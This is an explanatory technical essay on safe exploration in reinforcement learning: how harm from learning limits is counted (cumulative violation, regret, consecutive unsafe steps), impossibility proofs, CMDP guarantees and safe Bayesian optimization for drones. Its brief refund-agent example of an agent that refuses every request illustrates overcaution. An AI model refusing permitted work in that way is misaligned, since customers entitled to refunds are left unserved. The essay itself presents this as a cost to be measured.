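# The harm done while an AI system learns what it is not allowed to do

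## How the harm of learning a limit is counted

Many AI systems must learn during use which actions they are not allowed to take. A delivery robot learns how slippery a hospital floor is when its wheels slide on it. A customer-service agent that lacks its employer's refund rules refunds opened goods, then learns that this is not allowed when a manager reverses the refund. A video feed learns that footage of surgery upsets a particular viewer after showing that viewer some. Each system finds a limit by breaking it. A limit is a condition that an action must satisfy to be allowed (the technical literature says "constraint"), and an action that breaks a limit is a violation. Harm is the damage that a violation does to somebody or something, and it can be large, small or nil.

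AI safety researchers call the problem "safe exploration". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the phrase into the field with the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The problem is older in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) cites work on it from 2008.

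### Four sources of a limit

A system can come by a limit in four ways, which differ mainly in who pays for the mistakes.

Designers can write a limit in advance instead of leaving the system to learn it. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter programmed to override whatever it has learned with a fixed climbing manoeuvre when it gets too close to the ground. This prevents violations as long as the designers know everything that can go wrong, which is plausible for a helicopter but much less so for an agent that runs a power grid. Missing a danger harms the people nearby, while writing the rule too broadly harms everyone who could have used the forbidden action.

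The system can also infer the limit by watching others, for example in recordings of experts at work, and it does no harm while it watches. But it sees only what the experts do, so if none of them ever uses a particular corridor, it can't tell whether that corridor is forbidden or just a longer route.

A system that learns in testing makes its mistakes in a simulator, a laboratory or a set of dummy accounts, where a violation wastes some time or breaks a part. Amodei and colleagues thought that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator perfectly captures every complex situation. The robot, the refund agent and the feed described above were learning in deployment, on real people, property or data. Ray and colleagues expected learning in deployment to become more common, since human behaviour is among the hardest things to simulate.

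Most systems will draw on several sources at once. The delivery robot may have a top speed that an engineer wrote down, a habit of keeping right that it copied from human porters, and a braking distance that it learned in a test hall. But it can learn how much grip this floor has only by driving on it.

### Budgets, regret and cumulative violation

Counting violations requires some model of the learner. A policy is the rule by which the system picks its actions, given what it observes. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which is roughly a game with two scores. At every step the system is in some state, picks an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The step yields a reward, for progress on the task, and a cost, for doing something the designers want it to avoid. The best policy is the one that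 earns the most reward among those that keep within a cost budget, the total cost a policy may incur in one run and still count as safe:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the average total reward and average total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the budget.

Ray and colleagues argue for scoring cost and reward separately because subtracting one from the other would force the designer to guess how heavily to weight the cost. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour. If it is too severe, the system may learn nothing, and nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. Critics of the two-score approach reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it produces an unsafe system just as a mistake in the reward does.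 Ray and colleagues grant that the cost function needs specifying too, but favour separating it partly because prohibitions are easier to reuse across tasks than goals are. For example, a cost for striking a person is useful whatever the robot is building.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in some runs. Suppose the budget is 25, and a policy has a cost of zero in nine runs out of ten and 240 in the tenth. Its average is 24, so it counts as safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to state a limit. One of them requires the total cost to stay within the budget in every run, which this policy fails to do, and a stricter one caps the cost of every step. The average remains popular largely because it has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms can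 handle both.

All this describes the policy a learner should end up with. Two running totals describe how it gets there. Cumulative violation is the total amount by which the learner has exceeded its limits so far. If $g_t$ is the distance from the limit in round $t$, positive when the action is over the limit and negative when it is under, then after $T$ rounds

$$\text{violation}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(g_t, 0)$$

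Regret is the performance the learner has lost so far, compared with the best behaviour that respects the limits. If that behaviour earns $r^*$ per round and the learner earns $r_t$, regret is the sum of $r^* - r_t$.

Cumulative violation and regret measure opposite errors that an agent can make when it doesn't know a limit. A refund agent that refuses every request never breaks a refund rule, so its cumulative violation stays at zero, but its regret grows with each customer who was entitled to the money. If the agent grants every request instead, its cumulative violation grows with each refund the rules forbid. Its regret may even be negative if the reward is customer satisfaction, because it is compared with an agent that keeps to the rules. A low figure for either total therefore means little without the other.

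### Equal totals, unequal harm

Suppose learner A exceeds a limit by 0.1 50 times and learner B exceeds it by 5 once. Both have a cumulative violation of 5. If harm grows with the square of the excess, which is plausible for a moving robot because its kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, then A has done 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 units of harm and B has done 5² = 25.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
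|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 50 | 1 |
| Excess each time | 0.1 | 5 |
| Cumulative violation | 5 | 5 |
| Harm, if it grows with the square of the excess | 0.5 | 25 |
| Harm, if every violation does one unit | 50 | 1 |

The ranking depends entirely on how harm is assumed to vary with the size of a violation. In the last row, every violation does the same harm however far it goes, as when each one trips an alarm and stops a production line, and A is fifty times worse than B. Choosing the right row requires knowledge of the floor, the customers or the viewer, which a record of violations can't provide. For a viewer, even the unit for measuring the excess is unclear.

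*Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) builds the squared version into the learning problem. Its algorithm keeps the sum of squared excesses over $T$ rounds from growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$, and the squaring penalizes a learner like B heavily. The paper also bounds the excess in each round by a constant times $T^{-1/6}$, provided there is a single smooth limit, the run is long enough and the first action is not too far over the limit. This bound shrinks slowly, since $T^{-1/6}$ is still a tenth for a run of a million rounds, but earlier work on such long-term limits had no bound for single rounds.

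The harm also depends on the surroundings. Engineers usually set a limit some way short of the point where damage occurs, and Ray and colleagues note that in practice avoiding harm means staying away from the hazards that lead to it. A robot that breaks its speed limit in an empty corridor commits a violation but hurts nobody. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two self-driving car accidents in which US investigators attributed the probable cause more to the lack of adequate safety measures around the system than to the technical failures themselves. The same software error would have done less damage under a more attentive operator.

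If the total sums $g_t$ itself, without the $\max$, a round of extra caution cancels a round of excess, and a learner can keep breaking limits while its total stays at zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for having crashed the vehicle into a wall. They report that almost all the guarantees then known for primal-dual algorithms concerned this signed sum. These algorithms are a widely used family of methods that raise the penalty for cost when the learner is over the limit and lower the penalty when the learner is under it. These methods tend to swing back and forth across the limit, so a learner can be unsafe in every second episode and still score zero. Müller and colleagues also found such cancellation in their simulations.

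Some limits do let a learner make up for going over by going under later, though. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) compares three totals for a learner that alternates between 1 under and 1 over the limit. After 1,000 rounds, the signed sum is 0, the sum of the excesses alone is 500, and the largest net overspend over any unbroken stretch of rounds is 1. The third total equals the reserve needed to cover the overspending, so it suits a battery, a credit line, or a refund agent with a monthly allowance, but not a limit where every breach is unacceptable.

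The choice of measure also affects which guarantees are possible. Aggarwal proves that when the learner observes its excess only through random noise of an unknown kind, no algorithm can keep both regret and the sum of excesses growing more slowly than the number of rounds. An algorithm can, however, control both regret and the reserve measure. Developers who want a guarantee therefore have a reason to choose the reserve measure even where the harm cannot be offset, so readers should check which measure a guarantee uses.

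### A falling average

Theorists generally regard a learner as successful if its cumulative violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average violation per round then shrinks towards zero. A common result is that cumulative violation grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, prove roughly square-root growth in the number of episodes for limits that apply at every step, where a violation at one step cannot be offset at another. Their result does not require a known safe start, which is an action or policy that the learner knows to be allowed before it begins.

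If the total violation equals the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring constants, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round. After a million rounds, the average has fallen to 0.001, but the total has risen to 1,000. A chart of the average would make the system look ten times safer, even though the people affected have absorbed ten times as much violation. The total is higher still if the rounds are split among separate learners. If a hundred feeds each learn one viewer's limits from scratch over 10,000 rounds, they also use a million rounds between them, but their total violation is 100 × 100 = 10,000.

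An average also hides short periods when violations are frequent. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the violation rate in a moving window beside the average since the start of training. The moving-window rate shows short bursts of violations when the learner enters unfamiliar conditions.

For some uses, even square-root growth in violations is too much. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the examples of power grids, where repeated violations add up to thermal and mechanical stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may do irreversible harm. Its algorithm starts by treating the limit as tighter than it is and relaxes this margin as evidence comes in. Cumulative violation then stays nearly constant however long the learner runs. However,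 the bound on regret grows as $T^{5/6}$, which for a million episodes is 100,000 (again without constants), compared with 1,000 for the methods in the paper's comparison that let both regret and violation grow with the square root of $T$. Safety doesn't explain the whole difference, because these are upper bounds and the new algorithm also guarantees that its latest policy settles down, which those methods do not. But the analysis does find that reducing violations conflicts with reducing regret, because a wider margin also rules out actions that were allowed.

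### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

The measures so far ignore the order in which violations happen. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that the usual limit on expected total cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which is the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. If two robots each spend 20 steps out of 1,000 sliding, one that slips 20 separate times and recovers at once each time scores 1, while one that has a single long slide scores 20. Most people would rather be near the first robot, even though both are unsafe in 2 percent of steps.

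The measure detects a learner that exceeds the limit and cannot get back under it. It misses learner B, whose single excess of 5 is a run of length one, and it would rank A as far worse than B if A's 50 small excesses happened to come in a row. It seems best used alongside a measure of how large the excesses are.

Researchers have since proposed several other ways to measure when violations happen, but none has become standard. *CSPO* (2026) reports how many training epochs a learner takes to get back under its budget after going over, which is like the length of a run but counted in epochs instead of steps. It also reports the share of epochs over budget, but only after the first 30 percent of training, which leaves out the period when the learner knows least. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tracks when cost builds up in the worst tenth of a trained policy's episodes. In the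 navigation tasks, it builds up over substantial parts of the episode.

The broadest comparison of harm during training is in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. *CRAX* measures how far a method's cost exceeds the budget, averaged over all of training and divided by the budget, so 0.5 means an average overshoot of 12.5. Of the four methods compared this way, P3O learned fastest on average and generally broke the limits most. On a task in which a humanoid must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, its average overshoot was more than the entire budget. All four methods respected the limit by the end of training on that task, so a table of final results would show them as equally safe, even though three had gone over budget earlier in training. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within budget throughout but barely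 learned the task.

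## Mathematical results on what a learner can avoid

FOCOPS kept within its budget on the humanoid task but barely learned to do it. A better algorithm might have managed both. Experiments cannot rule that out, because nobody can test every algorithm, but a proof can if the problem is simple enough to state exactly. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2025) studies a learner that must respect a limit in every round without knowing where the limit lies. It gives an algorithm that does this with a modest loss in performance for some kinds of limit, and proves that no algorithm can do so for other kinds.

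### What happens in each round

Learning runs for $T$ rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The learner sees the current situation, such as what a customer has bought.
2. It picks an action, which has to be allowed.
3. The outcome follows, and from it the learner can work out how well every possible action would have performed.
4. The learner gets a noisy reading of how far its own action was from the limit.

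The learner therefore gets much more information about performance than about the limit. For example, a refund agent might be able to tell from a customer's reply how pleased the customer would have been with any refund, but the company gives feedback only on the refund the agent paid.

An action $a$ in situation $x$ is allowed if $f^*(a,x) \le 0$. The learner is not given $f^*$, but it is given a family of candidate functions that contains $f^*$. This family encodes everything the designers know in advance, for example that the strain on a gripper is proportional to acceleration. If $f^*$ is not in the family, the guarantees no longer apply. The learner also has a known safe start, which here means at least one action that every candidate allows.

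### Aiming at one set and playing from another

As readings come in, the learner discards the candidates that fit them badly. Write $F_t$ for those that remain in round $t$. They define two sets of actions:

$$O_t = \{a : f(a,x_t) \le 0 \text{ for some } f \in F_t\}$$

$$P_t = \{a : f(a,x_t) \le 0 \text{ for every } f \in F_t\}$$

$O_t$ contains the actions that might be allowed, and $P_t$ contains those that are certain to be allowed. As long as the true limit is still among the candidates, every action in $P_t$ is allowed and every allowed action is in $O_t$. An unlucky run of noise could lead the learner to discard the true limit, so these guarantees hold only with a high probability, which the designer chooses.

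In each round the algorithm first picks a target from $O_t$, using an ordinary learning method that ignores safety. It then converts the target into an action from $P_t$, which it takes. It picks targets from $O_t$ because that set is sure to contain the best allowed action, so targets that do well relative to the rest of $O_t$ will, over time, do about as well as the best allowed action. A learner that picked targets only from $P_t$ could settle on the best action it already knew was allowed and never discover that a better one was allowed too. The algorithm takes actions only from $P_t$ because $O_t$ may include forbidden actions that it cannot yet identify.

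The conversion is the difficult step. The converted action usually performs worse than the target, and this loss is worthwhile only if the action also reveals something about the limit. Sridharan and Yoo measure how much an action can reveal by its width, the largest difference between the remaining candidates' predictions for it. If all the candidates make the same prediction for an action, trying it cannot eliminate any of them.

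Suppose the performance lost in the conversion is never more than $\kappa$ times the width of the action taken. The total loss from caution is then at most $\kappa$ times the sum of the widths. For many families of candidates that sum grows slowly, because readings of wide actions keep ruling candidates out. (The technical condition is a small "eluder dimension", which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each one can still surprise a learner who has seen all the others.)

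### Why some limits cannot be learned without breaking them

Without a known safe start, every action is forbidden under at least one candidate set of rules, so the learner's first action may be a forbidden one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) makes the same point about catastrophic actions in general. An agent that can identify them only by trying them has to guess, and it can never guarantee low regret without some further assumption.

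A known safe starting action may still not be enough. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which an action is a list of numbers and the limit is that a weighted sum of them must not exceed zero. The learner doesn't know the weights, and the only action it knows to be safe is setting every number to zero. That makes the sum zero whatever the weights are, so the learner finds out nothing about them, however often it repeats the action. A robot has the same problem if it must learn how slippery a floor is and knows only that standing still is safe.

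The general proof starts from a set of actions that are all certainly allowed. Suppose the learner is told the exact value of the limit function at every action in this set, which is more than it could learn by trying them. Suppose also that for each action outside the set, at least one candidate for the limit function agrees with all of these values and forbids the action. A learner that guarantees no violations cannot take any action outside the set, because the candidate that forbids it might be the true limit. It must therefore choose an action inside the set, where it already knows the limit's value. It learns nothing new about the limit, so the same restriction applies in every later round.

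If the best action in the set performs worse than the best allowed action by some amount $c$, the learner loses at least $c$ per round:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \ge cT$$

With $c = 0.3$, that is at least 3,000 after 10,000 rounds. More computing power or a better algorithm would not lower this bound, because the argument depends only on what the learner can know.

Learning is impossible here because the learner must never exceed the limit. Sridharan and Yoo also analyse a learner that may exceed it as long as its total violation stays small relative to $T$. This learner can take its targets without converting them, and in the weighted-sum example both its regret and its total violation grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. Their theorem is about the signed sum, but an action in $O_t$ can exceed the limit by at most its width, so the same reasoning covers the excesses alone.

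The proof also assumes that the learner learns about the limit only by acting. A learner that can ask a mentor, meaning a person or system it consults before acting, may be able to leave the set without risking crossing the limit.

### An example with one unknown number

Suppose a robot arm accelerates a load of unknown mass $\theta$, and the gripper holds as long as the force is at most 1. Force is mass times acceleration, so an acceleration $a$ is allowed if $\theta a \le 1$. The designers know that $\theta$ is between 1 and 4, and they want the arm to move as fast as it can.

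At the start, only accelerations up to $1/4 = 0.25$ are certainly allowed, though anything up to 1 might be. The learner aims for 1 but scales down to 0.25. It then measures the force as 0.5, with an error of at most 0.1. The true force was between 0.4 and 0.6, so $\theta$ is between $0.4/0.25 = 1.6$ and $0.6/0.25 = 2.4$. Accelerations up to $1/2.4 \approx 0.417$ are now certainly allowed, so the learner has extended its safe range by two thirds without any risk.

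The table continues the example. It assumes that $\theta$ is 2, so the true limit is 0.5, and that each measurement happens to be exactly right, although the learner knows only that it is accurate to within 0.1.

| | Acceleration tried | Certainly allowed up to | Possibly allowed up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | none | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| After trial 1 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
| After trial 2 | 0.417 | 0.446 | 0.568 |
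| After trial 3 | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.563 |

The safe range grows towards 0.45 but no further, because at 0.45 the force might be as high as $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$. If the error could be a constant fault in the sensor, the learner can never get past this point and loses 0.05 in every round from then on, which is a small example of the impossibility result. If the error is random and averages out over repeated trials, the learner can get arbitrarily close to 0.5.

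The acceleration known to be safe at the start also matters, because an error of 0.1 in the force becomes an error of $0.1/a$ in $\theta$, so gentle trials measure $\theta$ poorly. If the arm had started at an acceleration of 0.05, it would have measured a force of 0.1, give or take 0.1. That is consistent with any mass from 0 to 4, so it would not have narrowed the range of possible masses. If the errors were random, the learner could average over many trials, but it would need 25 times as many at 0.05 as at 0.25 for the same precision.

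### How much performance caution costs

The robot arm has a linear limit, one in which the quantity to be kept down is proportional to the action. For linear limits and losses with $d$ unknown numbers instead of one, Sridharan and Yoo prove that their algorithm never breaks the limit, with high probability, and that its regret is of order

$$\frac{d}{b}\sqrt{T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $b$ is the radius of the region known to be safe at the start. Halving that region doubles the bound, much as the gentle trials above would lead one to expect.

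Chaudhary and Kalathil (2022) proved the earlier result, $T^{2/3}$, in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*. Their algorithm also needs a safe action to start from, but it first explores around that action to estimate the limit and then, in a separate phase, optimizes within the estimate. A rough calculation explains the exponent. If the learner explores for $N$ rounds, it loses about $N$ in performance, and its estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. It has to stay that far inside the limit for the rest of the run, so it loses about $T/\sqrt{N}$ more. The total loss is smallest when $N$ is around $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that means 10,000 rounds of exploration and a total loss of about 20,000.

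Every action that Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm takes near the limit is also a measurement, so the algorithm has no separate exploration phase. By round $t$ its estimate is wrong by about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it loses about that much in the round, and the losses add up to about $2\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. For a million rounds the total is 2,000, a tenth of the earlier figure, with constants left out of both. Sridharan and Yoo credit a concurrent paper by Hutchinson and colleagues with the same improvement.

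### Actions that have nothing to do with each other

All this works because a trial at one acceleration gives information about others. Many limits have no such structure. Suppose a refund agent knows that it may refund unopened goods. There are ten other kinds of refund, and the company allows or forbids each one independently of the rest. The agent learns nothing about opened goods by refunding unopened ones. The impossibility proof therefore applies, and if the agent must never break a rule, it will only ever refund unopened goods.

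If the agent may break rules, it can try each of the ten actions once. Assuming the company's response is clear, the agent will know all the rules after at most ten violations. With the numbers used earlier, the choice is between at most ten forbidden refunds and a loss of 3,000 over 10,000 rounds. Most companies would presumably accept the forbidden refunds, but not if one of the ten actions deleted the customer database.

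Sridharan and Yoo can handle a finite list of actions only by assuming that the actions are connected. Any two candidate rules must differ by at least some fixed amount on at least one action known to be safe from the start. For example, the agent might know that the company uses either a strict or a lenient rulebook. Both allow refunds for unopened goods, but each refund uses up more of the agent's allowance under the strict one. By watching its allowance as it pays these refunds, the agent can find out which rulebook applies, and so whether it may refund opened goods. Designers who want an agent to learn rules without breaking any would have to provide such connections or tell the agent the rules.

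### What other guarantees assume

Several other papers prove guarantees for learners that start out knowing more or less than this. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the two-score model from the previous section and gives one algorithm for learners with a known safe policy and another for learners without one. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases for systems with several goals. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) allows the limit to change from round to round. Zuo and colleagues, whose square-root bound for step-by-step limits appears in the previous section, assume only that a safe policy exists.

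| Result | What the learner knows beforehand | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sridharan and Yoo | Some allowed actions | None in any round |
| Hamoud and colleagues | An allowed first action and the fastest possible drift | None in any round |
| Liu and colleagues, first algorithm | A safe policy and its average cost | No policy over the limit on average |
| Liu and colleagues, second algorithm | The average cost of some safe policy, but not the policy | A fixed total, after offsetting |
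| Li and colleagues, without a known policy | That a safe policy exists | A fixed total, all in an opening phase |
| Zuo and colleagues | That a safe policy exists | A total that grows as the square root of the number of episodes |

Each of these results, except the one on drifting limits, holds with high probability. If that probability is 99 percent, one learner in a hundred may do worse than the table indicates, and the theorems do not bound how much worse.

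### Zero violation on average

Liu and colleagues' first algorithm runs the known safe policy until it has a fair estimate of the costs. It then switches to the policy that appears to offer the most reward among those that would be safe even at the high end of its cost estimates. Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes and is inversely proportional to the slack, the distance between the safe policy's cost and the limit.

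"Zero violation" here refers to a policy's average cost, and it permits more than the phrase suggests. The algorithm of Li and colleagues for a known safe policy is a striking case. At the start of each episode it chooses at random between a new policy and the fallback policy, a cautious one that it knows to be safe, and it sets the odds so that the average cost stays within the limit. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that cost at most 1 each, the limit is 25 and the fallback costs 10 on average. In the first episode the algorithm knows nothing about the new policy, so it assumes the worst possible cost of 100 and gives the policy a probability of one in six:

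$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 100 = 25$$

The new policy in that first episode picks its actions uniformly at random, so there is a one-in-six chance that the system acts at random for its first 100 steps. Under the theorem's definition, this is not a violation. That may be acceptable for a limit on energy use, but hardly for a limit on collisions.

The calculation also shows why such results need two assumptions that *Learning When Not to Learn* describes as easy to overlook. The first is that there is a limit to how bad a violation can be. If the harm from an episode could reach 1,510 instead of 100, the new policy's share would fall to one in a hundred, and with no limit it would fall to zero, so the learner could never try anything new. The second is that the learner knows how much slack the fallback has.

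Li and colleagues show that the learner can do without the second assumption if it runs the fallback repeatedly until it has a reliable estimate of the cost, and only then starts to explore. In the example above, with a run of a million episodes and a failure probability of 1 percent, their formula gives a maximum of about 7,000 episodes of measurement. No violations occur in that time, but the system performs no better than its fallback.

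### Limits that drift

In the results so far the limit stays where it is. Hamoud and colleagues let it move, on the condition that its value changes by at most $\delta$ from one round to the next for every action. Their simplest algorithm takes the limit from the previous round, tightens it by $\delta$, and chooses the best action that satisfies the tightened version. The proof that this is safe takes one line. If $g_t(a)$ is the excess of action $a$ in round $t$, then

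$$g_t(a) \le g_{t-1}(a) + \delta \le 0$$

A second algorithm achieves the same result with less computation. It reduces its caution in small steps when it is far from the limit and increases it in large steps when it is close.

For the robot arm, if $\theta$ was 2 in the last round and the force could drift by up to 0.05, the learner would choose an acceleration of 0.475 instead of 0.5. It would lose about that much each round for as long as the limit could keep moving that fast. The regret bound reflects this loss, growing more slowly than $T$ only if the drift per round shrinks as the run gets longer.

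The learner also gets much more information than Sridharan and Yoo's does. After each round it sees the whole limit function, including its value for actions it did not take. And a sudden change voids the guarantee. Hamoud and colleagues say so themselves, although they mention red lights among their motivating examples, and a signal that turns red moves the limit at the stop line all at once. (An amber light gives drivers the warning that this learner would lack.)

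### A fixed total of violation

When the learner knows of no safe policy, the next best guarantee is that its total violation stops growing. Liu and colleagues achieve this by making the learner aim for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxing the stricter limit over time. The learner breaks the real limit in the early episodes and stays below it later.

However, their total is a signed sum over episodes, the kind that Müller and colleagues objected to. The fixed total can also be enormous. It is roughly proportional to

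$$\frac{H^5 S^3 A}{(\text{slack})^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For a toy problem with ten steps, ten states, five actions and a slack of 5, this is already 20 million, before constants and logarithms. It is an upper bound, and a real run may do far better. But a developer who reads that violation is "bounded" has learned only that it stops growing eventually.

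Li and colleagues count only the amounts by which limits are exceeded, so staying below a limit at other times does not offset a violation. Their learner begins with an estimation phase, in which one part of the algorithm looks for low-cost policies while another repeatedly shifts weight toward the limits those policies exceed most. The phase ends once the policies together have accumulated enough slack below the limits. The total violation is at most the length of the phase times the largest possible cost of an episode, and every policy after the phase is safe with high probability, however long the system remains in use.

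Because all the violations come at the beginning, a developer could try to have them happen in a test hall, provided the hall behaves like the place where the system will work. If each robot goes through the phase in its own building, the total number of violations multiplies, as it did with the separate video feeds. The fallback policy that comes out of the phase picks one of the phase's policies at random and follows it for an episode. It may pick an early one that broke the limit, so the fallback policy is again safe only on average.

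### Violation that keeps growing

Unlike Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues takes actions that might be allowed. It rules out an action only when the evidence shows that the action is unsafe, so it finds forbidden actions by taking them.

How much violation this causes depends on how far the forbidden actions exceed the limit. To detect that an action exceeds the limit by some gap on average, a learner needs a number of trials proportional to one over the gap squared. A gap of 0.1 takes about 100 trials and a gap of 0.01 about 10,000. The total violation is the gap times the number of trials, which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so actions slightly over the limit produce more total violation than actions far over it. If the harm from each trial grows with the square of the gap, though, both cases do the same total harm, since $100 \times 0.1^2$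 and $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2$ are both 1.

This also explains the square root. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the worst gap is about 0.01, just too small to detect in time, and it adds up to 100, the square root of 10,000. Zuo and colleagues prove that if every forbidden cost exceeds the limit by at least some fixed gap, the total grows far more slowly, only with powers of the logarithm of the number of episodes. A rule that is either kept or clearly broken has such a gap, but speed and spending limits don't, because an action can exceed them by any amount, however small.

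Some actions do little harm themselves but can lead to a state in which every further action is forbidden. Zuo and colleagues count these actions as unsafe too, so the learner has to discover where the dead ends are. If no action seems allowed, the algorithm ignores the limit and picks the action with the highest expected reward. This is a natural place for designers to add an emergency stop. Rare dead ends are the hardest to find. If an action leads to one only once in a thousand times, the learner will take it a thousand times on average before it sees the dead end.

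## Robots that learn their physical limits

The robot arm in the previous section had a limit with a known formula and one unknown number. Engineers seldom have a formula for the point at which a drone becomes unstable or a car starts to skid. Robotics researchers therefore often rely on a weaker assumption, that similar settings give similar results. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm built on this assumption. It searches for the best-performing setting and tries only settings that should perform above a fixed floor. Sui and colleagues applied it to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in patients with spinal injuries. Roboticists soon adopted it, and the approach is now called safe Bayesian optimization.

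### How a safe trial certifies its neighbours

SafeOpt needs a known safe start, because otherwise its first trial would be a guess. It also needs a slope bound $L$, the most that performance can change when the setting changes by one unit. Suppose performance at setting $x$ is at least $\ell(x)$, and the floor is $h$. Another setting $x'$ is then safe too if

$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

For example, suppose the floor is 2, the slope is at most 10, and a drone scores at least 5 with a gain of 0.4. (A gain determines how strongly a controller reacts to an error.) The score would have to drop by at least 3 to reach the floor, and the gain would have to change by at least 0.3 for that to happen, so every gain from 0.1 to 0.7 is safe. If the drone then scores at least 4 with a gain of 0.7, gains up to 0.9 are safe as well.

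The lower bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every setting and gives each prediction a margin of error. The margin is narrow near settings the robot has tried and wide elsewhere. SafeOpt looks for certified settings that might be the best or that might let it certify others if tried, and it tries the one with the widest margin.

The safe range grows in this way until it meets an unsafe stretch, which it cannot cross. If gains between 1.0 and 1.2 crash the drone and the best gain is 1.3, SafeOpt will never find that gain. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that SafeOpt will find the best setting a learner can reach from its starting point without a violation.

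### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The controller had two gains, one for the drone's distance from its target and one for its speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the score depended on how quickly and smoothly it did so. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which were certain to crash the drone.

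The algorithm started from a stable but sluggish controller and ran 30 trials, none of which fell below the floor. The first three were close to the starting point, and the later ones spread out as the safe region grew. The final controller was fast and smooth. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which has no safety constraint, would have started with the combination of settings with the most uncertain performance, which makes the drone unstable.

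The floor applied to performance as a stand-in for stability, since an unstable drone usually scores badly. But a drone can score well and still come too close to a wall. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), separates safety from performance, so a setting must be certified for each safety limit as well as score well.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped the slope bound, because it was one more number for the user to choose. They relied only on the Gaussian process's margins, set at two standard deviations.

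### A bound that users have to guess

Two standard deviations is a rule of thumb. In SafeOpt's theory the margin is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, where

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $t$ is the trial number, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ trials can reveal, and $B$ is a bound on how complicated the performance function is. With $\gamma_t = 1$ and a failure chance of 1 percent, the second term alone gives a margin of about 390 standard deviations at the thirtieth trial. Margins that wide can stop exploration, so users choose a small number instead.

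Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of used a rule-of-thumb factor of 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial test function with a factor of 2, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. The other 7,138 runs tried none, so the quadrotor's clean record is weak evidence that the rule of thumb is safe.

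Later theory gives much narrower margins that are still valid. Fiedler and colleagues tested these margins with the allowed chance of failure set to 1 percent. None of 10,000 runs failed when they entered the correct value for the function's complexity. When they entered a quarter of that value, 1,338 runs failed, though a valid guarantee would have allowed only about 100.

On a real robot, nobody knows the correct value of this complexity measure, which is called the RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) norm. It is larger for functions that vary sharply, but it has no direct physical meaning. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of characterizing it and found none that an engineer could use to calculate it from what they know about a machine. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because users can't tell what counts as high, and a high guess makes the margins so wide that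 the search gets stuck.

Their repair, called LoSBO, takes the norm out of the safety test. A trial with measured score $y$ certifies a neighbouring setting if

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

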